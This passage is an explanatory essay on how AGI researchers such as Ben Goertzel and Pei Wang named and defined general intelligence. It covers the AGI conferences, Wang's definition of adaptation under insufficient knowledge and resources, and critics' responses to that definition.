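# How AGI researchers defined general intelligence: Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and the AGI conferences

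## How "artificial general intelligence" became the name of a research field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with general-purpose capability rather than skill at one narrow set of problems. It is also the name of the research field that tries to build such systems. Executives and journalists now often use the term for a machine that outdoes people at everything, but the few dozen researchers who established it in the 2000s cared mainly about breadth. Chief among them were Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran small AI companies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia. The group wanted a label for work that most of their colleagues had abandoned. They agreed on the label, but they have never agreed on what "general" means.

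### The aim that AI gave up

The founders of AI in the 1950s set out to build thinking machines comparable to the human mind. An early attempt, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until each could be handled by a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but it could not learn. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel attribute the small range of problems it could handle to its rigidity. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project also missed its goals. Wang's online history *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated) says that mainstream AI moved to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard.

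AGI researchers call the result "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one task or domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis, and the research aimed at building them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, approve of the field's shift toward building on existing theories and basing its claims on theorems, experiments and real applications. Wang and Goertzel quote that view in their *Introduction* to the 2012 collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* and grant that applied AI has achieved a good deal. But they complain that the field has split into parts that nobody knows how to recombine.

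The disagreement was about whether progress on separate abilities adds up to general intelligence. If it does, then work on chess and work on vision both bring general intelligence closer, and nobody needs a separate field. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it mostly doesn't, because the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They had no working system to prove this, and they admitted that none of the general approaches had been "terribly successful yet". The general approach also had a known drawback. Peter Voss, another early AGI developer, conceded that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become chess champion if its engineers had also designed it to learn language and direct air traffic.

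By the 1990s, the aim of building general intelligence was an embarrassment. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". He and Pennachin compared the field's reputation to that of perpetual motion, but replied that physics rules out perpetual motion while no known science rules out AGI. This answers the claim that AGI is impossible, but it is a weaker reply to the more ordinary suspicion that, after decades of trying, nobody knew how to build it.

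### Finding the word

Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on these unfashionable projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives.

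Voss, who wrote one of the chapters, remembers it differently and counts himself as a co-inventor of the term, alongside Goertzel and Legg. His chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), is the best evidence from the time. In August 2002 it already used "AGI" throughout and gave the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase was therefore in use among the contributors, and in the subtitle, before it replaced the main title, and this is compatible with either account.

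Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" before either group, in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He was concerned about the danger of such machines, and his use of the term did not lead to a research programme.

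The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which he considered a needlessly insulting term for a program like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis that John Searle had made famous, roughly that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Someone can want to build a general problem-solver without having a view on that thesis.

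The new name had the advantage of echoing a term from psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a common factor, which he called g, for general intelligence, to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. IQ tests try to measure g. Later psychologists doubted that intelligence is a single capacity. One person's skills can vary a lot from domain to domain, and two people with the same overall level can have quite different profiles. Howard Gardner divided intelligence into separate types, such as linguistic, musical and spatial.

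The analogy with Spearman's g is loose, because g concerns how people differ from one another on tests, while the AGI researchers were asking how wide a range of goals, tasks and environments one system can handle, including ones nobody prepared it for. A population could have a strong g factor even if all its members coped very badly outside their usual surroundings. Pennachin and Goertzel thought human intelligence was "not all that general", because most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

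Goertzel acknowledged the faults of his own term but kept it. He thought "artificial" suggested a tool, and he wanted to build more than tools. He also said that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

### A book, a workshop and a conference series

Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence* at the end of 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. The editors presented the book as naming a body of research that had never had a name. Gubrud had already used the phrase, but that doesn't contradict their claim, which is about the research rather than the phrase.

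The name covered very different projects. Marcus Hutter contributed AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward with unlimited computation. Wang described NARS, a reasoning system that uses its own logic of uncertainty instead of probability theory. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve thousands of small neural circuits and assemble them into an artificial brain. Voss put off language and formal logic and aimed first at roughly animal-level learning, while Goertzel and Pennachin's own Novamente system combined several schools of AI. These projects had different goals, since an ideal that no computer can run is a different target from an animal's ability to learn. The editors nevertheless treated them as approaches to a single goal, and because the approaches contradicted one another, they warned that "a good percentage of the authors have got to be significantly wrong".

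In their own description, an AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and would control itself autonomously, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". They also expected it to learn from its environment and from teachers, to get better at novel types of problem with experience, and most probably to have some specialized skills as well as general ones. They wondered whether this list was modeled too closely on human beings.

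About forty researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006, and Goertzel and Wang edited the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In the preface, Goertzel wrote that the chapters in the earlier book, mostly written in 2002 and 2003, had contained a lot of mathematics that assumed near-infinite computing power, along with projects in their infancy. Now researchers had experiments to report, such as one in teaching Novamente to play fetch in a simulated world. On this evidence, he optimistically declared that the "AGI Winter" was thawing. The proceedings did bring some order to the discussion, because the designers of four systems answered the same questions about their architectures. One chapter also collected about seventy definitions of intelligence.

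The AGI conference series began in 2008 and a journal followed in 2009. Wang says that mainstream AI did not accept the perspective, so its adherents organized their own outlets. The nonprofit AGI Society runs the conferences. The society says on its page for *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* that over 500 people attend each year, in person and online. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a keynote in 2025, when the prize for the best AGI paper was $1,250. The society scheduled the 2026 meeting, *AGI-26*, for 27 to 30 July at San Francisco State University. By then, according to Musser, the pursuit of AGI had steered trillions of dollars of investment, nearly all of it outside this community.

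### A shared intuition and an open definition

Wang and Goertzel's 2012 introduction is the clearest statement of what these researchers had in common. They describe AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas. They drop the earlier book's references to worries and feelings and add two qualifications: a general system must work in various environments but not necessarily in all possible ones, and its solutions need not be correct or optimal. They write that the exact definition is "part of the subject matter of the AGI field", and that the field has no consensus on its objective or methods. Its members share the attitude that AI is one problem and that it is possible to attack it now.

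Most of them also believe that combining special-purpose systems will not produce a general one. Goertzel later called the underlying idea the core AGI hypothesis. It holds that creating and studying systems with sufficiently broad scope (human-level, for example) and strong ability to generalize is fundamentally different in kind from creating and studying systems with much narrower scope and weaker ability to generalize.

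This is a scientific and engineering claim, and it could be false. If someone achieved broad ability by steadily enlarging or connecting narrow systems, the field would lose its main reason to be separate. The claim also doesn't define general intelligence. It sets no threshold for "sufficiently broad", so people with quite different ideas of breadth can all accept it, which is probably why it works as a shared belief.

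In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) distinguished mathematical definitions of general intelligence from perspectives based on engineering and those inspired by biology. The mathematical definitions include Legg and Hutter's measure and Goertzel's own formulas, which all score an agent across many environments. Goertzel also sorted AGI designs into four families. Symbolic systems work on explicit, logic-like representations. Emergentist systems are meant to produce intelligence through the interaction of many simple parts. Hybrids combine these two approaches, and universalist designs are attempts to scale down an ideal such as AIXI to something a computer can run.

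Wang went at the letter "G" directly. He lists four things that people have taken it to promise:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics attack this version, but according to Wang no AGI researcher has ever proposed it.
- It can solve all problems that humans can solve. This is the popular reading today, and the one behind the view that large language models are the right path.
- It can solve all computable problems. AIXI belongs here. The reading is exact, but AIXI itself is not computable.
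- It can *try* to solve any problem that one can represent to it. This is Wang's own reading, for NARS, and he admits that critics find it vague and unintuitive.

In practice, a system can be general under one of these readings but not another. A system that attempts everything and often fails is general under the last reading but not the second. A system that matches people at every human job by having a separate routine for each might satisfy the second, but most of the AGI community might consider it cheating.

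Researchers who disagree about the rest of the definition still share roughly one idea: a general system should be able to handle a new kind of task by gaining more experience, without more programming. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". Voss wanted a system to learn its capabilities rather than have them coded. The shared idea leaves open how much experience the system needs, how well it must perform afterwards, and in which environments.

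### A roadmap in place of a definition

In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to see how much progress they could make without settling the definition of general intelligence. Twelve of them published the outcome in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They borrowed a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, of building a general-purpose, educable system that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs that people do. They also took two lists, with small changes, from the cognitive scientists John Laird and Robert Wray: eight characteristics of suitable environments, tasks and agents, and twelve requirements for the system's architecture. For example, the environment should be complex, changing and open, so that a fixed library of objects is not enough. The first architectural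 requirement turns a familiar intuition into a rule that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent.

Adams and colleagues then drew a map of human development. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages of individual growth from infancy to adulthood, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and their culture's tools. They placed seven scenarios on the map, defining a scenario as a set of tasks together with an environment, because they held that a task means little without one. For example, much of the engineering in a car that can cross a desert course carries over to city driving, but the new surroundings force the designers to rethink the tasks.

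- *Video games.* The system learns a wide range of games, some unknown to its developers, from the picture, the sound and the score.
- *Preschool.* A robot, or an agent in a virtual world, plays with blocks and balls and talks with its teachers.
- *Reading.* It works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests.
- *Stories and scenes.* It watches a film and retells it in words, or does the reverse.
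- *School.* A virtual student joins a real high-school class and has to keep up.
- *The Wozniak test.* A robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The idea came from Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that any robot ever would.

There are seven scenarios if the robot and virtual preschools are counted separately. The group intended them as milestones for comparing research, not as a contest. Some teams started from perception and movement and others from language and logic, so any fixed order would have favoured somebody's method. Each scenario was to include specific tasks and a way of scoring them. In one preschool example, Sam sees Ben put a ball in the red box and leaves the room. Ben then moves the ball to the blue box, and the agent must say where Sam thinks it is. The group would have counted doing well on tasks covering half the areas of competence, in several scenarios,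 as very substantial progress, and covering 90 percent as "almost there".

A developer can satisfy any such list by writing a separate program for each item and a switch to choose between them. Adams and colleagues recognized this weakness and recommended broad families of tasks in settings not fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool rather than a particular one. They pointed out that many of the tasks test learning itself, and conceded that their list of competences was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. Because both axes of the map they agreed on are based on human development, it measures how close a system has come to people, which is the second of Wang's readings, and has no obvious place for a machine that is general in a nonhuman way.

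The tests have lasted better than the plan to coordinate research around them. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In response, the AGI Society reviewed researchers' earlier proposals, including the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

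## Pei Wang's definition: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) argued that researchers who disagree about what intelligence is are unlikely to agree on a test for it. He then argued for defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he had been working on since his 1995 doctoral thesis. Under this definition, a system can be general without being good at many things.

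Wang did not expect to produce a consensus. He separates a word's dictionary definition, which is how people use it, from a working definition, which is how a researcher intends to use it. The dictionary definition of AI is easy, because AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a submission is in scope, but it would be hopeless as the goal of a project, since AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things. He adds that everybody who claims to do AI has a working definition, even those who think discussing the definition is a waste of time, and that they reveal it by what they build and how they evaluate it.

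### Carnap's four tests

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to replace the loose everyday idea of probability with a precise one. Before proposing anything, he set out four requirements that a good replacement should meet. Wang applies them to intelligence:

- *Similarity to common usage.* The definition must cover an ordinary human being, or it is about something else. It must also leave room for intelligent animals, machines and extraterrestrials, and it should exclude a program that sorts a list.
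- *Exactness.* It should draw a boundary, or at least show how to judge degrees. Defining intelligence by "mind" or "thinking" doesn't help, because those words are just as vague.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should guide the people building a system, above all by telling them which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.
- *Simplicity.* A few essential features should account for many others. Wang's reason is practical: a simpler concept is easier to use.

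These requirements often conflict, and Wang admits that researchers will weight them differently. Researchers can use them to show that one definition is more exact or more fruitful than another, but they can't choose the best definition overall until they decide how much each requirement matters. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also begins with Carnap's criteria, but for a different purpose. He wants a definition that allows humans and AI to be compared fairly.

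### Five ways for a computer to resemble a person

Wang describes any agent by its percepts P (what comes in), its internal states S and its actions A (what goes out), each a sequence over time. Every working definition of AI requires a computer C to be similar to a human H in some respect, and he finds five such respects in use. In the table, small p and a stand for a single percept and a single action, which he treats as a problem and its solution.

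| Perspective | What should be similar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | A faithful simulation of the brain |
| Behavior | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | A machine that passes the Turing test |
| Capability | pᶜ ≈ pᴴ, aᶜ ≈ aᴴ, for certain problems | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| Function | aᶜ = fᶜ(pᶜ), aᴴ = fᴴ(pᴴ), fᶜ ≈ fᴴ | A planning algorithm |
| Principle | Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ), Aᴴ = Fᴴ(Pᴴ), Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ | NARS, AIXI |

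Wang objects that defining intelligence by the brain's structure is too human-centered. Flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject many good aircraft. He says that if copying the brain turned out to be the only way to get intelligence, researchers should call their work brain modeling instead of AI.

Defining intelligence by behavior has a similar fault. What people say and do depends on their biology and culture as well as their intelligence, so an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Alan Turing acknowledged that a machine might think in a way very different from ours, and he offered his test only as a sufficient condition for thinking.

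Defining intelligence by capability fits the way people judge one another. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that "intelligence" usually means "the ability to solve hard problems". But this definition depends on which problems count. If all of them do, AI is another name for computing. If the only ones that count are those people can solve and computers can't, each problem stops counting once a computer can solve it, and AI becomes whatever nobody has done yet. Wang also thinks the method matters. Most people wouldn't call a program intelligent if it worked by trying every possibility, even if it solved the problem perfectly.

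Most AI textbooks take the function view, with chapters on functions such as search, reasoning, learning and planning. Wang prefers this to the capability view because it gives the field a subject of its own. But he objects that researchers who specify each function in isolation produce parts that rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, human learning is closely connected to everything else the mind does, while machine learning researchers usually treat learning as an algorithm that turns data into a finished model. He thinks the difficulties engineers face when they later try to connect such parts are mainly theoretical.

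Wang puts his own work in the last category, principle. In the table, the small f maps one problem to one solution, while the capital F maps everything an agent has experienced to everything it does. Wang is betting that a single rule of rationality underlies F. Many researchers doubt this, and some call the search for such a rule "physics envy". Wang accepts that most people won't be convinced until somebody builds a system this way and others recognize it as intelligent.

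Wang does not see these five as parts of one project. Many researchers would, comparing them to roads that all lead to Rome, or to the parts of an elephant touched by different blind men. Wang prefers a poem by Su Shi about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Each is a view of the whole mountain, so nobody can build the mountain by adding the views together. All five features occur together in a human being, but designers who generalize from different features will often make different decisions, and their machines will grow less alike.

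Brain simulation is the obvious counterexample, since an exact copy of the brain might seem to achieve the other goals too. Wang replies that human behavior also depends on a human body and a human life. His reply is convincing for behavior but less so for principle, because an exact copy would presumably follow whatever principle the brain follows, even if nobody could say what it was. So he has a good case that progress on one goal needn't bring progress on the others, but a weaker case that it never will. His practical advice, that a project may have several of these goals but should treat one as primary, depends only on the first claim.

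### What the definition requires

Wang starts from what computer scientists mean by computation. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer defines it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm that carries out the mapping step by step, and runs the algorithm on each case. The procedure is fixed and repeatable. This approach fails when the problem isn't well defined, when the system has no algorithm for it, or when the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system can spare. People run into all of these difficulties and mostly get by, and Wang thinks "intelligence" refers to this ability.

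The full version of his definition applies to anything that processes information. Such a system is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings even though its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Sufficient knowledge would mean knowing a perfect procedure for the problem at hand. Sufficient resources would mean being able to afford that procedure, chiefly in time. Wang's Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) is that an intelligent system can't generally count on either. It imposes three requirements:

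- *Finite.* The system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to manage them and not merely spend them.
- *Real-time.* New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has some time limit, if only "as soon as possible". A correct answer that comes too late may be worthless.
- *Open.* Nobody restricts the content of what the system may be told or asked, only the form. It has to deal reasonably with information that contradicts its beliefs and with jobs beyond its present skills.

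AIKR describes the system's overall situation, and many individual tasks may still be easy. Even when the system solves a problem, Wang holds that its knowledge and resources were insufficient when it started, because it couldn't know then whether they would be enough.

AIKR differs from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", which also concerns decision-makers with limited time and information, because it requires openness. A bounded system could cope by accepting only tasks within its range, which Wang doesn't allow. Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, paraphrases the issue as the "autonomous handling of novelty". In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he points out that the physical world presents too many combinations of circumstances for anyone to work out the right responses in advance and store them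 in a table.

The other half of the definition is adaptation, by which Wang means using past experience to predict the future and limited resources to meet unlimited demands. It happens within the lifetime of a single system. Evolution doesn't count, because its changes arise without regard to experience and selection acts on them afterwards. An attempt to adjust based on experience counts as adaptation even if it makes matters worse. Learning from the past improves a system only if the future resembles the past, and nothing guarantees that.

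Under Wang's definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Wang does not think intelligence is always better. Instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and nothing works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is useful where things change, but not too fast.

### Two delivery planners

A parcel company's route planner might take a list of addresses and a map of driving times and find the fastest route by checking every possible order of stops. With 12 stops there are about 479 million orders, which a computer checking a billion a second can get through in about half a second. With 20 stops it would need about 77 years. Better algorithms can handle far more stops, but they are still fixed procedures that depend on the map being right and the problem being to find a fast route.

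Suppose that at two in the afternoon the police close several roads, and the drivers need new instructions within thirty seconds. A hospital also asks the company to collect a blood sample and keep it cold, which no customer has requested before. The planner's map is now wrong, its algorithm may not finish in time, and its input form has no field for temperature. The drivers will get a bad route, a late one or an error message.

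A planner that met Wang's definition would keep a provisional route ready and improve it until the thirty seconds ran out. It might have learned from earlier closures that traffic backs up on the ring road about an hour later. It has experience with ice cream but not with blood, and it could reason by analogy that the van should take the sample straight to the laboratory. The next day it would have more experience, so it might choose a different route for the same list of addresses. If the police reopened the roads after ten minutes, the detour would have wasted time, but it would still count as adaptation because it was reasonable given the information the planner had.

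On an ordinary day, the company should use the fixed planner. Its engineers could also add a deadline and live traffic data, as navigation apps do. The planner could then handle the closed roads and the thirty-second limit, but not the blood sample or the next request that nobody foresaw. Of the three requirements, openness seems to contribute most to making a system general.

### General rules and learned skills

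To meet this definition on a computer, which can only run algorithms, Wang writes algorithms for the individual steps of reasoning but not for whole problems. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) has inference rules that apply to any subject. From "A is B" and "B is C", for example, it can derive "A is C". NARS combines such steps as it runs, and it divides its time among tasks according to priorities that depend on its experience. When a task recurs, the contents of memory have changed, so the system may reach a different answer by different steps. It is called non-axiomatic because none of its beliefs is an axiom. Each belief has a measure of how much the evidence so far supports it, and new evidence can change that measure.

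Wang's meta-level consists of the inference rules, grammar and control routines, which he designs and which stay mostly fixed. Beliefs, goals and skills belong to the object level, which the system acquires mostly from experience and can always revise. Learning, planning and the other cognitive functions are aspects of a single reasoning process rather than separate modules.

NARS is general at the meta-level, where its built-in rules apply to any content. It needs new experience, but no new program, to take on an unfamiliar kind of task. The planner, for example, would have a built-in ability to draw analogies but would have to learn about ice cream. A newly started NARS can therefore do very little, yet it is already about as general as it will ever be. The group that met in Knoxville in 2009 would have scored it close to zero on their preschool and high-school scenarios, but Wang would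 have attributed that score mainly to how little education the system had received.

This makes generality a property of the design, so one can judge it partly by inspecting the design. A system with weak rules could also count as general because it attempts every task, even if it learns very slowly. The 2019 paper uses NARS and shows that the definition can guide design decisions, but it has no experiments on how broad the system's skills become with experience. Wang also says that anyone who already has an efficient program for a job should use that program instead of NARS.

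### Disagreements with Legg and Hutter

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also looked for a principle. In 2007 they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and formalized it mathematically, with AIXI as the ideal agent. Wang admires the definition's exactness and simplicity and doesn't call it wrong, but he thinks it does worse on similarity and fruitfulness. He also objects to two of its assumptions.

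Legg and Hutter assume that the environment is a computable probability distribution, unknown to the agent. They justify this by noting that standard physics contains no law that is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Wang replies that physics provides descriptions of the world, not the world itself, and that people describe the same environment at different levels of abstraction, in ways that aren't exactly equivalent. He also says that in this framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. That seems too strong, because in Hutter's mathematics what happens next can depend on everything the agent has done, and only the law that governs the environment stays fixed. The two theories do differ in that an agent under AIKR can't assume even that its future experience will follow a fixed distribution.

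The other assumption is that resources don't matter. Legg and Hutter wrote that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", since people do not normally judge a thing's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Judged by common usage, this is his better objection, since most people would think less of a chess player who needed a thousand years for each move.

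### Why there is no room for superintelligence

People who predict superintelligence assume that there are many levels of intelligence above the human one. Wang says that whether those levels exist depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines may well surpass us, perhaps inevitably, because their set keeps growing while ours stays about the same. If intelligence is a principle, whoever builds an intelligent machine has understood the principle well enough to implement it. The machine may beat people at many problems, but it will remain comprehensible. Wang would call beings that worked on a principle beyond human understanding "artificial gods", and he sees no use in discussing them.

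This argument is less reassuring than it sounds. A designer can understand the principle of a system without being able to predict what it will do, and Wang himself says that the behavior of NARS depends on its experience and on processes that never exactly repeat. He also holds that a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it adapts. His definition therefore seems to allow a machine that works on familiar principles but runs much faster and is far more intelligent than any person, and much of the worry about superintelligence would apply to that machine too.

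### Measuring the rate of learning

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the distinction between rules and skills into a proposal about tests. Let S(t) be a system's score on some set of problems at time t, and let S′(t) be the rate at which the score is changing. S(t) measures skill. He argues that S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence, and he uses the two quantities to tell kinds of system apart:

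- In ordinary computation the score is constant, so S′(t) = 0.
- In machine learning as usually practiced, the score rises during training and then levels off, so S′(t) starts above zero and falls toward it.
- In an adaptive system such as NARS, learning never ends, and S′(t) is roughly a positive constant.
- In a superintelligence, S(t) and S′(t) would both keep growing. He regards this as a merely theoretical possibility.

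If the fixed delivery planner scores 90 out of 100 in both January and December, while the adaptive one improves from 30 to 70, the fixed planner is more skilled all year but the adaptive one is more intelligent. Wang thinks IQ tests work for people because people start life with similar abilities, so whoever knows more at a given age has probably learned faster. Computers don't start out alike, and engineers can build one that excels at an IQ test and does nothing else.

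The proposal fits awkwardly with the 2019 definition, which treats adaptation as the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. A rising score measures success, but a system could adapt sensibly and its score could still fall because the world then changed. Wang partly allows for this by saying that each test only contributes evidence and that no single test can settle the matter. He also prefers ranking systems to measuring them. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a system's degree of intelligence is m/n if it is more intelligent than m of the n systems comparable with it.

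Wang thinks it makes sense to compare NARS with a human or an animal, since they all adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, but not with an AI system whose designers meant something quite different by intelligence. He finds his definition partly similar to François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. But he considers ARC, the set of puzzles Chollet designed to go with that definition, too dependent on vision to suit NARS.

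### Language models

In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Wang combined his five perspectives on AI with the three readings of "general" he considers reasonable, giving fifteen possible meanings of AGI. He accepted that ChatGPT was relevant to one of them, a machine that behaves like a human and can solve the problems humans can. NARS fits another, a system that follows a unified principle and tries to solve whatever problems it meets.

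Wang also accused people of confusing a general-purpose technology with a general-purpose system. Engineers can apply deep learning in many fields, but a program that plays Go and a program that translates are still two specialized systems. The distinction is sound, but it is a weaker objection to ChatGPT, which does many different jobs with one model.

Wang's main objection was that a language model imitates what people say. He pointed out that ChatGPT reasoned well on some topics and badly on others, often depending on how much training data it had, whereas logic shouldn't depend on the topic. He also thought such systems would probably be useless for problems beyond the current human consensus, but later models have proved him wrong about that.

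By 2025 Wang was relying less on particular failures of language models. In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (Wang 2025), he noted that each new model usually fixes some of the last one's mistakes. He accepted that the models can solve many reasoning problems, but argued that they do so without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense. A system can learn and later revise a belief such as "lightning implies thunder", but the rule that lets it conclude Q from P and "P implies Q" has to be built in and work automatically. In his view, a language model can be taught such rules, but will acquire them only as more learned, revisable beliefs.

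This hardly matters to someone who defines intelligence by capability, as long as the answers are right, but it matters a great deal to Wang, who expects generality to come from the built-in rules. He is still willing to use language models as tools, and his current work includes NarsGPT, which connects one to NARS.

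## What other researchers objected to in Wang's definition

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which published Wang's 2019 article, invited 110 experts to comment on it. Forty-two declined and 48 did not answer. Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) published the other 20 commentaries and a fourteen-page response from Wang in *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”*, and reported no consensus. Since fewer than one in five of the invited experts took part, the issue is a good guide to the possible objections but not to how common they are among researchers. Wang has also addressed many of the same points elsewhere, especially in his online book and his 2022 report on measurement.

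An earlier survey looked more favorable to Wang's definition, with 58.6 percent of its 567 respondents agreeing with it. But the respondents selected themselves, and people who volunteer to answer questions about defining intelligence may be unusually sympathetic to this kind of work, so the survey can't show what share of AI researchers accept the definition. It does show that far more people agree with the definition than work on NARS. Agreeing with a definition also doesn't mean preferring it to all the others. Chen nevertheless counts definitions of this kind among those closest to a consensus.

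### Does the field need one definition?

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought Wang's definition "perfectly fine" as one definition of AI but would not endorse it as the only one. *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020) defends a "big tent". Wang had argued that researchers use a definition to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Stone replied that this is why the field needs many definitions, so that different groups can study different features. He added that it will need new ones as its tools improve.

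Stone prefers a broad description of the field that he helped to write in 2016. It covers any science or technology inspired by the way people sense, learn, reason and act, even if it works quite differently from people. Both the fixed delivery planner and NARS would count as AI under this description. Stone therefore sees no need for a separate label such as AGI. He also rejects the argument that policymakers need a single definition. In his view, AI is not one thing, so governments should regulate particular technologies sector by sector.

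Wang had already granted that rival definitions have theoretical and practical value. But he thinks their variety has a drawback. He concluded in 2022 that no benchmark or milestone can serve all AI systems, because systems built on very different ideas of intelligence can't be compared. Stone can accept that drawback more easily, because he doesn't think of AI as a single thing that somebody will build. His objection doesn't stop Wang's definition from guiding Wang's own project, but it does count against Wang's stronger claim that the various kinds of AI research share a name "mainly for historical, rather than theoretical, reasons".

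William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, objected in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) that Wang's article "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" defines only intelligence and ignores the word "artificial". He thinks that word matters because part of Searle's case against strong AI is that an artificial system would lack the biology that real intelligence needs. Wang's definition is easy to repair by adding "made by people", which is what Thórisson takes "artificial" to mean.

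Rapaport's own definition is a bigger challenge to Wang's. He would replace "artificial intelligence" with "computational cognition", a branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. By cognition he means belief, emotion, language, perception and planning, among other things, and he expects research to make each item precise. Wang can't accept this, because he contrasts intelligence with computation. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he writes that computer science assumes sufficient knowledge and resources while AI assumes they are insufficient, so AI is not part of computer science.

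Rapaport answers that AI programs have relied on heuristics from the beginning. He defines a heuristic for a problem as an algorithm for some other problem whose solution is good enough for the first. For example, a delivery planner that can't find the fastest route through 20 stops could send the driver to the nearest unvisited stop each time. That rule always finds the nearest stop, and the resulting route is often good enough. So it is wrong to suggest that ordinary programming works only when there are enough resources to run a perfect procedure. Wang acknowledges several such techniques in his book, including "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer until interrupted. He replies that each technique deals with one kind of shortage and assumes there is enough of everything else. The nearest-stop rule saves time, for example, but doesn't account for a blood sample that has to stay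 cold.

Rapaport and Wang also disagree about whether researchers who study cognition piece by piece will be able to combine the pieces. Rapaport suggests separate modules with a central coordinator, and notes that mathematics and physics have made progress despite being fragmented. The comparison is not very reassuring, since nobody has to combine the branches of physics into one working machine. But Wang has not shown that a coordinator would fail. This is the same dispute as the one over the core AGI hypothesis, and engineers are more likely to settle it than people comparing definitions.

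### Should success count?

Wang counts an attempt to adapt as intelligent even when it fails. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, then at Imperial College London and Cambridge, thought this gave too little weight to success. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they agreed that success isn't sufficient for intelligence, because a nematode worm can thrive on simple strategies if its needs are few and its surroundings stable. But they described two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might leave out.

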